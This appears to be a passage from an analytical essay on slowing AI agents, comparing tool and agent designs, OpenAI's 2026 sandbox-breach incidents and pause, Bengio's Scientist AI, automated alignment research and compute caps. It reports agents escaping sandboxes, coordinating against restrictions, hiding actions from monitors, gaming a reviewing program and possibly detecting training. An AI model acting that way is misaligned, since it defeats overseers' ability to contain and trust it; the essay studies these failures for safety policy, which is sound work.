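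The evidence that agents resist correction is weaker. The agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI's engineers wiped it, but the engineers had wiped it by accident while repairing something else. The wiki agent did react to an administrator who was deleting its pages, but it was protecting a set of notes and did nothing to stop anyone from shutting it down. None of these agents is known to have pursued a long-term aim of its own. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were trying to pass a test, and a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack thought the agent was not trying to break anything.

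The behaviour could also be a habit learned in training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. If so, better grading should teach the agents not to cheat. But if they circumvent restrictions because doing so helps with nearly any hard task, better grading will be less effective and the problem will grow with ability. The September incident somewhat supports the second explanation, because the task had nothing to do with hacking, OpenAI had tightened its security since July, and training already penalised this behaviour. It is only one case, though, and OpenAI calls it "a lot less severe" than some of the others.

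The breach required both kinds of failure. A question-answering model in the same leaky sandbox would have guessed wrong about the person and stopped, and an equally persistent agent in a secure sandbox would have wasted some computing time. Preventing the next breach could therefore mean restricting agents or improving containment, and improving containment looks less burdensome. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitors. The case for slowing agents depends on whether containment can keep up as they become more capable. The July and September incidents are both evidence that it has not kept up so far, at one of the richest companies in the field.

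### Can tools do the work instead?

People were arguing about whether to build tools or agents long before either was very capable. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the question in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the research group that Yudkowsky had helped to found. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky described a general AI that would likewise calculate which action best achieves some aim, then explain to a person the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation but carry out the action. He complained that the Singularity Institute had hardly considered the tool version, although it seemed much safer.

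Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most of the danger is in the calculation. A driver can check a route by looking at it, but nobody can check a plan to cure a disease when the plan has thousands of steps and some rely on biology that no human understands. The tool has to summarise such a plan and mention every side effect that people would mind. This requires a detailed model of what people care about, and giving an AI system such a model is a large part of the alignment problem. Yudkowsky concluded that building a planning tool would still require alignment experts.

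This is a strong objection to a general planner that searches through every possible course of action. It has much less force against AlphaFold, which does not recommend anything. It also leaves Karnofsky with an advantage. A person who does not understand a plan can refuse to carry it out, and an agent gives nobody that opportunity. (Scientist AI, a more recent proposal for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, belongs to the same family of ideas.)

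The essayist Gwern Branwen accepted that tools might be safer but argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that they would lose to agents. His economic argument is that having a person approve each step is slow and expensive. A trading firm whose program only recommends trades will lose to one whose program makes them, because the opportunity has gone by the time anyone reads the recommendation. Every user of a tool therefore has a reason to let it act without approval, even if no developer set out to build an agent.

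OpenAI's response to the July breach illustrates this. Its monitoring software works like a tool: it reads what an agent is doing and alerts a person, who decides whether to stop the agent. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI is responding to a problem of too much autonomy by giving its safety systems more of it, and eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous in the most severe cases, because people react too slowly.

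Branwen also argued that agency helps a system learn, because a system that chooses what to look at next can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 at which "safe" becomes "unsafe", to within a thousandth. It would need about a thousand random examples, but only ten if it could choose each one, because asking about the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range each time, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Branwen extended the idea to choosing how long to think, which data to train on and how to design the next system.

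This shows that developers will use agent-like methods to train good systems, but the finished system need not act in the world. A chess program can learn by choosing moves in millions of games against itself and still only play chess. The distinction is harder to keep when the training tasks involve running code and using websites, because the model learns to act on computers and the same skills work outside training.

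The most developed reply to Branwen is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the Future of Humanity Institute report that gave translation as an example of a safe superhuman service. Drexler accepts that AI will automate most work, including AI research, but thinks it can do so through many separate services, each with a limited task, budget and time. One might write a piece of code, another might test it, and people or further services would combine the results. Drexler thought this arrangement would make a single agent with lasting goals unnecessary, though he did not claim that such agents are impossible. He also thought services could help people defend themselves against any that somebody built.

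One objection is that whatever combines the services starts to look like an agent. The July breach suggests another. The agents' tasks were limited much as Drexler recommends, since each agent had one problem with one answer and was supposed to work alone. They became dangerous when they shared information across tasks and adopted one another's goals. Drexler can reply that the other limits were missing. OpenAI says that the agents mainly responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and a strict budget would have stopped many of them earlier. That seems right, but it means that limiting tasks does little unless someone also enforces limits on computation and communication.

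Both sides of the old debate were partly right. The first widely used general models were chatbots that only answered questions, so tools did come first. Companies turned them into agents within a few years, for roughly the reasons Branwen gave.

### What a rule could regulate

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer writes scaffolding, a program that gives the model a goal and a list of commands it may use, such as "search the web" or "run this code". When the model writes a command, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to write the next command. This loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. If the text becomes too long, a file of notes can serve as memory. The basic loop takes a few dozen lines of code, so a law against scaffolding would be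 very hard to enforce.

Early agents of this kind worked poorly. AutoGPT, a popular free program from 2023, often repeated itself or lost track of what it was doing. Later agents improved largely because developers trained the underlying models on long tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. A rule could therefore cover this training, an agent's access to tools, how long it may run, or its release to customers. The table shows how four simple rules might have affected the two OpenAI incidents and a coding agent like the one that translated Bun in under two weeks.

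| Rule | July breach | September incident | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on long tasks | Less likely | Less likely | Much less capable |
| A person approves every use of a tool | Prevented, if the person paid attention | Prevented, if the person paid attention | Perhaps thousands of approvals |
| A person approves each further hour | Smaller, but later agents could use earlier agents' notes | Perhaps shorter | About 300 approvals |
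| No release without a licence | No effect | No effect | Needs a licence |

The last row is the most surprising because governments usually regulate products when companies sell them, but both incidents happened inside OpenAI before any release. A rule that covered only deployment would have missed the July breach, which OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, still calls the most severe event the company has seen.

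A rule about training would act where much of the behaviour seems to begin. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication increased during training, and believes it grew out of deliberately training agents to work together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related problem with a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do something unwanted. Tests before deployment had missed some of the model's failures, and OpenAI suspended internal access to it while developing better tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised that decision in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, but he regards models that circumvent their instructions in order to finish a task as a classic alignment failure, which better monitoring would not cure.

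A ban on training for long tasks would also prohibit the training needed to correct agents' behavior. OpenAI, for example, is now building exercises that reward an agent for stopping when a task is impossible and for keeping to its permissions when it comes across exposed credentials. A regulator could allow these exercises and prohibit other training on long tasks, but it would then have to inspect the content of a company's training tasks, which is much harder than counting computations.

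Limits on tools are easier to state, and OpenAI already has one. Since August 2026, it has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For Astra, its most capable model at the time, the requirement covers all tool use, including ordinary use after training. These rules combine a level of ability, a kind of access and a stage of development. Aguirre's triple intersection also combines several properties, but OpenAI's rules are easier to apply because an engineer can see whether a model has tools, whereas autonomy and generality are matters of judgement.

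### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI used the same kind of line to stop work altogether after the incident of 20 September. It ended the affected training run, then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model after training. This is among the closest any company has come to carrying out the strategy's first step, slowing agents, though the pause was brief and covered only OpenAI's own systems.

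The wording is ambiguous. "With tool-use" might apply only to inference, in which case OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models, which is roughly how the Los Angeles Times reported it. Or it might apply to all three activities, in which case OpenAI could have continued any training that did not involve tools. The difference matters a great deal for the sequence. On the first reading, OpenAI could not stop its leading agents without also stopping the development of its leading models, whereas on the second it separated agents from other AI and stopped only the agents. When it resumed work, OpenAI mentioned reinforcement learning and "internal inference", which fits the second reading slightly better. The two readings may differ little in practice, because so much of the training of leading models now involves tools.

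The reference to internal inference also suggests that customers could keep using OpenAI's products. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that an earlier pause, in August, stopped only some high-risk training and testing of models that could run code or reach outside systems, while product work and most research continued. The September pause was wider, but it still applied only to the most capable models at one company.

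According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. It says the pause lasted 11 days, which implies a start date of 20 September, the day of the incident. The public learned of the wider pause on 25 September, less than a week before it ended.

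OpenAI had said it would resume training only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These were real exit conditions, and the red-teaming did find weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that the testers could "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no easy route to the internet that would also hide an agent's activity from its monitors.

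But OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. An outside pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in 2026, published in October, found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The conditions also covered only containment and did not require evidence that the next agent would be less inclined to look for gaps in it. OpenAI did say that it would not resume training the model involved.

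Before it resumed training, OpenAI tested its sandboxes by having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. Since the pause covered tool use by the most capable models, these agents must either have run on weaker models or had an exemption. Weaker models would be a poor test of sandboxes that have to hold stronger ones, and an exemption would mean that the company needed its most capable agents to make them safe.

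### How much already depends on agents

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it measures lines of code, which are a poor guide to value. It also does not show that the company would lose four-fifths of its output without agents. If engineers now check Claude's code instead of writing their own, they could go back to writing it. If they write as much as before and Claude's code is additional, the total is now at least five times what they write, and the loss would be far greater. The truth is probably in between, but in either case a company that works like this would have to reorganise most of its programming to give up agents.

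Limiting agents could also slow the rest of AI development, which weakens one reason for starting with them. The people who develop narrow tools and question-answering models use coding agents, and would work more slowly without them. A rule could exempt agents that work only on approved projects, as long as somebody checked that the projects were what the developers claimed. It could also freeze agents at their present level, so that developers could keep the ones they have but not train agents to run for longer or with more permissions.

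A freeze of this kind is easier to start than a withdrawal, but it would leave in place agents that have already broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to have comparable abilities soon. Defenders will then want their own agents to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI's agents did this during the tests that ended the September pause, when they found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

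## What could narrow tools contribute before superintelligence?

The delay will make superintelligence safer only if the tools people build in the meantime supply something the third step needs. Above all, that step needs a way to control a system more capable than its makers. People would also want to know that nobody was building superintelligence in secret, to have computers that a hostile system could not easily break into, and to judge well when to go ahead. Six kinds of tool might help.

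| Tools for | What they would give the third step | Is a narrow system enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and science | Benefits that make waiting easier, but little about control | Often |
| Monitoring computing hardware | Evidence that nobody is breaking the rules | Yes |
| Formal verification of software | Computers that are harder to break into | For finding proofs, but not for deciding what to prove |
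| Forecasting and collective decisions | Better judgement about when to proceed | Rarely |
| Enhancing human intelligence | More capable researchers, after a long wait | Perhaps |
| Alignment research | A method of control | Probably not |

### Science, chips, software and decisions

Aguirre argues in *Keep The Future Human* that better nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist, because the world already has nuclear physicists and they want better tools. A narrow system like AlphaFold is enough when the hard part is a prediction. But much of biology is deciding what to test next. Zitnik (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that to do this, AI would have to reason over days to months and learn from tests that are slow, costly and only partly informative. Feedback is easier to get in mathematics, because a program can often check a candidate solution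 immediately and at almost no cost.

An agent that plans experiments for months may still be narrow. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that works only on yeast. Its software searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology for logical patterns, which the researchers combined with chemical measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses. Within limits set by people, a language model then helped design experiments, robots did much of the physical work, and the results shaped the next questions. One finding was that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. Aguirre's rule would probably allow this work, but a rule against all agents would stop it.

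Narrow tools would contribute indirectly. The computer scientists Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that governments may find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of AI's benefits safely. That would help people keep up the slowdown of AI agents, but it would not prepare them for the third step, because studying yeast will not teach anyone how to control a superintelligence.

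Monitoring hardware is more directly relevant, and it needs little AI. Aguirre wants the United States to fund it as part of an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable systems, but the location checks and licences he describes are mostly chip engineering. AI could help by searching data-centre records for signs of a forbidden training run. Even an inaccurate narrow classifier would be enough. If data centres run 10,000 large jobs a month, ten of them forbidden, a classifier that flags nine of the ten and 1 per cent of the legal jobs would give inspectors about 109 jobs to look at. Most of the flags would be false, but inspectors would have about a hundredth of the work of checking every job. Developers would try to disguise their runs, so the classifier would need regular updating.

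Aguirre's project would also fund formal verification, the kind of mathematical proof about software that Tegmark wants. Engineers can now produce such proofs for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes that with AI to find the proofs, they could rewrite much of the world's software to be provably secure and prove that an AI system has a working off-switch. Secure software would help contain agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. Finding proofs is a narrow task, but rewriting existing software is the kind of job that the coding agent did on Bun. Someone also has to decide what to prove, because a proof that the off-switch works does not show that the system will never persuade people not to use it.

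For collective decisions, Aguirre imagines AI that traces a public claim back to the original data, and AI that helps large groups act together on problems like climate change, where nobody wants to move first. Better judgement of this kind would help governments decide whether a safety test is good enough, but it is hard to get from a narrow system. A weather model doesn't need political data, whereas forecasting whether a rival will break a treaty requires combining politics, economics and engineering. Forecasts can also change what they predict, as when an AI that people trust swings an election by predicting the winner.

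Narrow biological tools might be enough for Yudkowsky's plan to enhance human intelligence. They could, for example, identify relevant genes or interpret signals from brain implants. But they would do little to shorten the wait for enhanced children to grow up.

### Useful tools and relevant tools

The tools that are easiest to keep narrow contribute least to control. To work out how to control a superintelligence, a tool would have to understand how neural networks learn, how to write and test code, and what people would object to. A system with that knowledge could also help to build stronger AI. For example, if it discovered how training gives a model its goals, developers could use that to make a model safer or better at pursuing profit. Any tool from the second step that is relevant to control therefore seems to risk bringing superintelligence closer.

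There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to build a general system without goals, which the first two steps, as usually stated, don't include. The other is to let agents do alignment research under supervision, which means relaxing the first step's slowdown on agents.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues propose a system of the first kind, called Scientist AI. Its *world model* generates theories that might explain the available data, and its *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, someone might ask how likely a drug is to harm a patient, given the patient's age and the results so far.

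The world model does not pick a single best theory. It gives each theory a weight proportional to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

The first factor favours simple theories, since each extra bit halves a theory's weight, and the second favours theories that fit the data. Suppose there are only two theories about a drug. Theory A takes 10 bits to state (real theories would take far more) and gives the observed data a probability of 0.2. Theory B takes 12 bits and gives the data a probability of 0.8. B fits four times as well, but its two extra bits divide its weight by four, so the theories end up with equal weight. If A puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent and B puts it at 40 per cent, the inference machine should report the average, 20.5 per cent. An ordinary neural network might settle on A and report 1 per cent, because its training does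 not penalize it for choosing one of two equally good explanations.

No computer can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate the average over them. Bengio and colleagues would train it partly on examples generated from the world model, and they compare this to Go. Playing Go well takes a large network, even though the rules fit on a page, but the network can practise on any number of games generated from those rules. The comparison favours their proposal because, unlike the rules of Go, the world's rules are not known. When they wrote, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains to be shown that the methods can scale up.

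Scientist AI would also use human writing differently from a language model, which learns to produce what a person might write. If a company states that its product is safe, Scientist AI would treat the statement as evidence that the company said so, and separately estimate whether the product is safe from all the information it has. *AI Safety* (2026) explains this distinction with a similar example. This training should allow the system to learn from dishonest writing without imitating it.

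### Why it might have no goals

Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could act only by answering questions and would have no goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that estimates the chance of rain has no such preference unless its makers penalize one kind of error more than the other. They give several reasons to expect Scientist AI to resemble the rain program.

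- Training adjusts the system to fit a fixed collection of data. Nothing it does in the outside world can improve its score.
- Each question has one correct probability, so a fully trained system cannot choose an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it cannot carry out a plan over time.
- People can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which prevents self-fulfilling predictions.
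- A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to state. Ten extra bits would divide its weight by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The first reason seems the most solid, because it removes the incentive behind instrumental convergence. The second applies only in the limit. A real network gives approximate answers, and its errors could be biased in some direction. The second reason also fails for questions with an impossible premise, where any probability is as correct as any other, so Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject them. The last reason concerns theories, but the network that draws conclusions from them could learn bad tendencies that aren't in any theory. Bengio and colleagues accept that this danger needs more research.

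Scientist AI's lack of memory is easy to undo. Scaffolding that repeatedly prompted the system for an agent's next action would turn it into an agent, as it does with a chatbot, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could build this deliberately or by accident. Scientist AI could therefore prevent accidents among people who want a tool, but stopping others from building it into an agent would take security and law.

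Their boldest claim is that the system would become safer with more computing power, because more training brings its answers closer to the correct ones. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. If they are right, a company would not have to choose between a more capable system and a safer one. But the guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit, and it doesn't establish how safe the system would be at any size someone could afford to build.

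### Science, guardrails and superintelligence

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses. The first is in science, where the system would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories. Testing the drug would be worthwhile because theories A and B disagree so much about the harm it does. People would choose among the suggestions and run the experiments, so this use does not require an agent.

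The second use is as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates some plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if that probability was too high. With a limit of 5 per cent, it would block the drug in the example, even though the drug is nearly harmless according to one of the two theories. A narrow system would not be enough here. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio's view that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. Until Scientist AI exists, he and his colleagues would use existing language models further trained to explain and estimate risks, though these would offer weaker assurance.

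The third use of Scientist AI, and the most relevant to the sequence, is to help researchers find out whether and how anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent. An agent given this job might propose code with a back door that served its own goals, and people might not notice. A system without goals would have no reason to add a back door. Bengio and colleagues think a safe superintelligence may become necessary for defence against a dangerous one that somebody else has built, but they do not assume that a safe one is possible or that people should want superintelligence for its own sake.

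If Scientist AI worked, the second step would produce what the third step needs. But Scientist AI would not be a narrow tool, because its intelligence would be fully general. It is meant to be safe because it lacks goals and has few means of acting. Such a system could presumably also explain how to train a more powerful agent. A guardrail could block the answer, but whoever controlled the system could remove the guardrail.

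### What LawZero has tested

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. TRT World puts its initial funding at $30 million, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* at $40 million. Either sum would soon run out if spent on a system on the scale of the leading models. Bengio plans to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the rest. In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

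Most of the published progress is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a LawZero team, develops a condition called consequence invariance. Roughly, training meets this condition if it would have produced exactly the same system even if the events that followed from the system's answers had been shuffled, so that a forecast that calmed investors instead caused a panic. Such training cannot have taught the system to prefer calm. Training on users' approval fails the condition, because different reactions from users would have produced a different model. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers and nothing in the training encourages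 that.

The argument depends heavily on its conditions. Consequence invariance gives a reason to assume, but does not prove, that training will not favour the dangerous systems among all those it could produce. The condition also does not make a system useful, since a program that gave the same answer to every question would satisfy it. The newer design reintroduces some action, because separate code searches or uses software tools when the system needs to. A guardrail withholds any answer it rates as too risky. People can audit that code, an advantage over an ordinary agent, but they have to trust the code and the guardrail as well as the predictor.

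Training for honesty also has a more general problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a true answer from an honest one, which reports what the system believes. Developers cannot observe those beliefs directly, so they can reward only truth, and an agent that learned to give true answers in training might still be dishonest elsewhere. This argument is about agents, and LawZero can reply that a system with no goals has no motive to lie. That reply assumes the system has no goals, which still needs to be tested.

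An experiment on LawZero's research page tested whether ordinary language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. Researchers disturbed that activity while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is in training and behave well only then, which would be a problem for anyone testing it. But the page lists no test of a working Scientist AI, so nobody yet knows whether the design can match the models that companies already sell. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most designs of this type differ significantly from the standard way of training leading systems,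 and Bengio and colleagues' long-term plan is to train theirs from scratch.

### Alignment research by agents

While LawZero develops a system without goals, other researchers have used agents for alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to correct ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48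 hours.

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The score on each was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so raising a model from 60 to 80 per cent scored 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so the agents could not succeed by improving the model on only one benchmark. A method that scored 0.5 on three benchmarks and 0 on a fourth scored 0 overall, although its arithmetic mean would be 0.375. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

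The best methods reduced all ten faults but did not eliminate them. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had no information about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every fault.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test an idea and improve it, which is most of what the agents did, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability tests, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.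 A fairer conclusion is that agents can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour, whereas Chen and colleagues paid each researcher $150.

Another of their experiments is closer to what the third step would require. They had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, correct all ten faults in an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's safety score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Some people hope that each generation of AI could align the next in a similar way. But the two models were almost equal in general ability, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score was based on the same kind of simulated conversation that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

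All of these faults were already well known and measurable, but the faults that matter most in a superintelligence may be neither. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of vague questions whose answers people cannot reliably check. Automated researchers could then make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even without trying to deceive anyone. Developers would believe they had solved the problem and go ahead. Agents also do worse at open-ended research in practice. When researchers gave leading agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers, the agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

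Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the reported results came from cheating, which is reassuring about this experiment, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

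The experiment is still the best evidence against building only narrow tools during the delay. General agents made measurable progress on alignment, and a strict version of the first step would have prohibited them. A freeze at the present level of ability would still allow them, since they ran on a model that already exists. They might not need the internet. In a single run on sycophancy, removing their access made no detectable difference, whereas removing the survey of earlier research lowered the score from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. The agents were also less inventive than their success suggests, since 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used variants of one technique. A simpler program that searched through known techniques might therefore do some of the same work.

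But the method works for any measurable goal. A company could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming ability, and the same agents would try to make the model more powerful. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to be harder to improve this way, because serious faults may appear only after days of work, while feedback on ability is easier to get. An exemption for alignment research would therefore require someone to check what the agents were actually trying to improve.

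### Are general agents easier to build than superhuman tools?

Chen and colleagues' agents also support an objection to the second step as a whole: general agents may overtake narrow tools before the tools have delivered much. To build a superhuman tool, engineers have to collect data for one field, decide what counts as a good answer and design a system to produce it, then start again for the next field. A general agent that kept learning could pick up one job after another with some human help, as a new employee does, and that may be easier. Nobody had to design a special system for reducing sycophancy, for example, because a general model could already do the work.

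Bengio and colleagues give the best reply to the objection about effort. They would make narrow tools from a general system that is not an agent, using distillation. Developers would train a new network on a larger one's answers in a single field, such as chemistry, and the new network would gain some of the larger one's ability, but only in that field. This answers the objection because engineers would not have to design each tool from scratch, and nobody would have to build a general agent. But it reverses the expected order within the second step, since people would have to build the general system and make it safe before they had the narrow tools.

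The objection is also stronger in some fields than in others. An agent that learns on the job needs frequent feedback, and in biology each test may take weeks. AlphaFold needed no such agent because it could learn from protein structures that biologists had spent decades collecting. A program, by contrast, runs or fails within seconds, so an agent can practise as often as its budget allows. General agents therefore have their greatest advantage in programming and AI research, where help is most needed for the third step.

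## Would the slowdown last long enough?

The tools that matter most for controlling a superintelligence will take years to build, if anyone can build them, so the slowdown must also last years. ControlAI asks for at least twenty years, but the LessWrong plan expresses doubt that any delay would last more than a few.

A slowdown can fail in several ways. Cheaper chips make illegal training runs easier to afford and to hide. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. A government can run a secret project, or its successor can abandon the slowdown. Better algorithms weaken a limit on computation even if everyone obeys it.

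### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Under a cap on computation, developers can still build more capable models by finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a little under a threefold fall each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the fall at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

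The table shows how these rates would affect a fixed cap. The last column starts from 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute under the cap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Cap that would cancel five years' gain |
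|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 243 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 6 | 6 | 216 | 7,776 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 50 | 50 | 125,000 | 312,500,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

At a threefold annual gain, a model trained at the cap five years from now would be about as capable as one trained today with 243 times as much computation. The rate in the bottom row is hard to believe for five years running, since an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, performs 3 × 10¹⁵ operations in about three seconds. But a single year at that rate would weaken the cap as much as three and a half years at threefold.

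Small differences in the rate compound into large ones. Ho and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. Over five years, a halving time of 5 months gives a 4,096-fold gain and one of 14 months gives about a 20-fold gain, so a regulator who fixed a cap today would have little idea how loose it would become.

These rates come from years when AI companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips. A slowdown that reduced both would probably reduce the rates too. However, recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*,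 Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

Some of that fall must come from larger training runs, so it does not give a rate for the table. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to its long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. The change might also be a measurement artifact, since OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. Still, the next five years may not resemble the years Ho and colleagues studied.

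### What a falling cap would require

A cap that fell every year could cancel the gain, and Aguirre accepts that his might have to fall. Governments would then have to forbid training runs that were legal a year earlier and monitor ever smaller computers. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters unmonitored if they had no more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. If the gain were threefold each year, that limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to keep the same protection. After three years, even a single chip would be over the limit.

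Cheaper chips make a cap on computation easier to break, even though the cap itself stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computing halves every two years while algorithms improve threefold a year. After five years, the hardware needed to reach a given ability would cost about 1,400 times less. If that hardware costs $500,000 now, it would cost about $360 then, and a regulator would have to police gaming computers.

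Pachocki proposes a limit on results instead. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain log-perplexity until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Better algorithms would not loosen this limit, because a model that predicts text better has a lower log-perplexity no matter how little computation its training used. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR staff member, speaking personally, calls this much better than measuring computation alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

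Log-perplexity is a poor measure for slowing agents, though. It describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and misses the later training that makes it good at long tasks. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit set in 2023 just past GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress that turned chatbots into agents.

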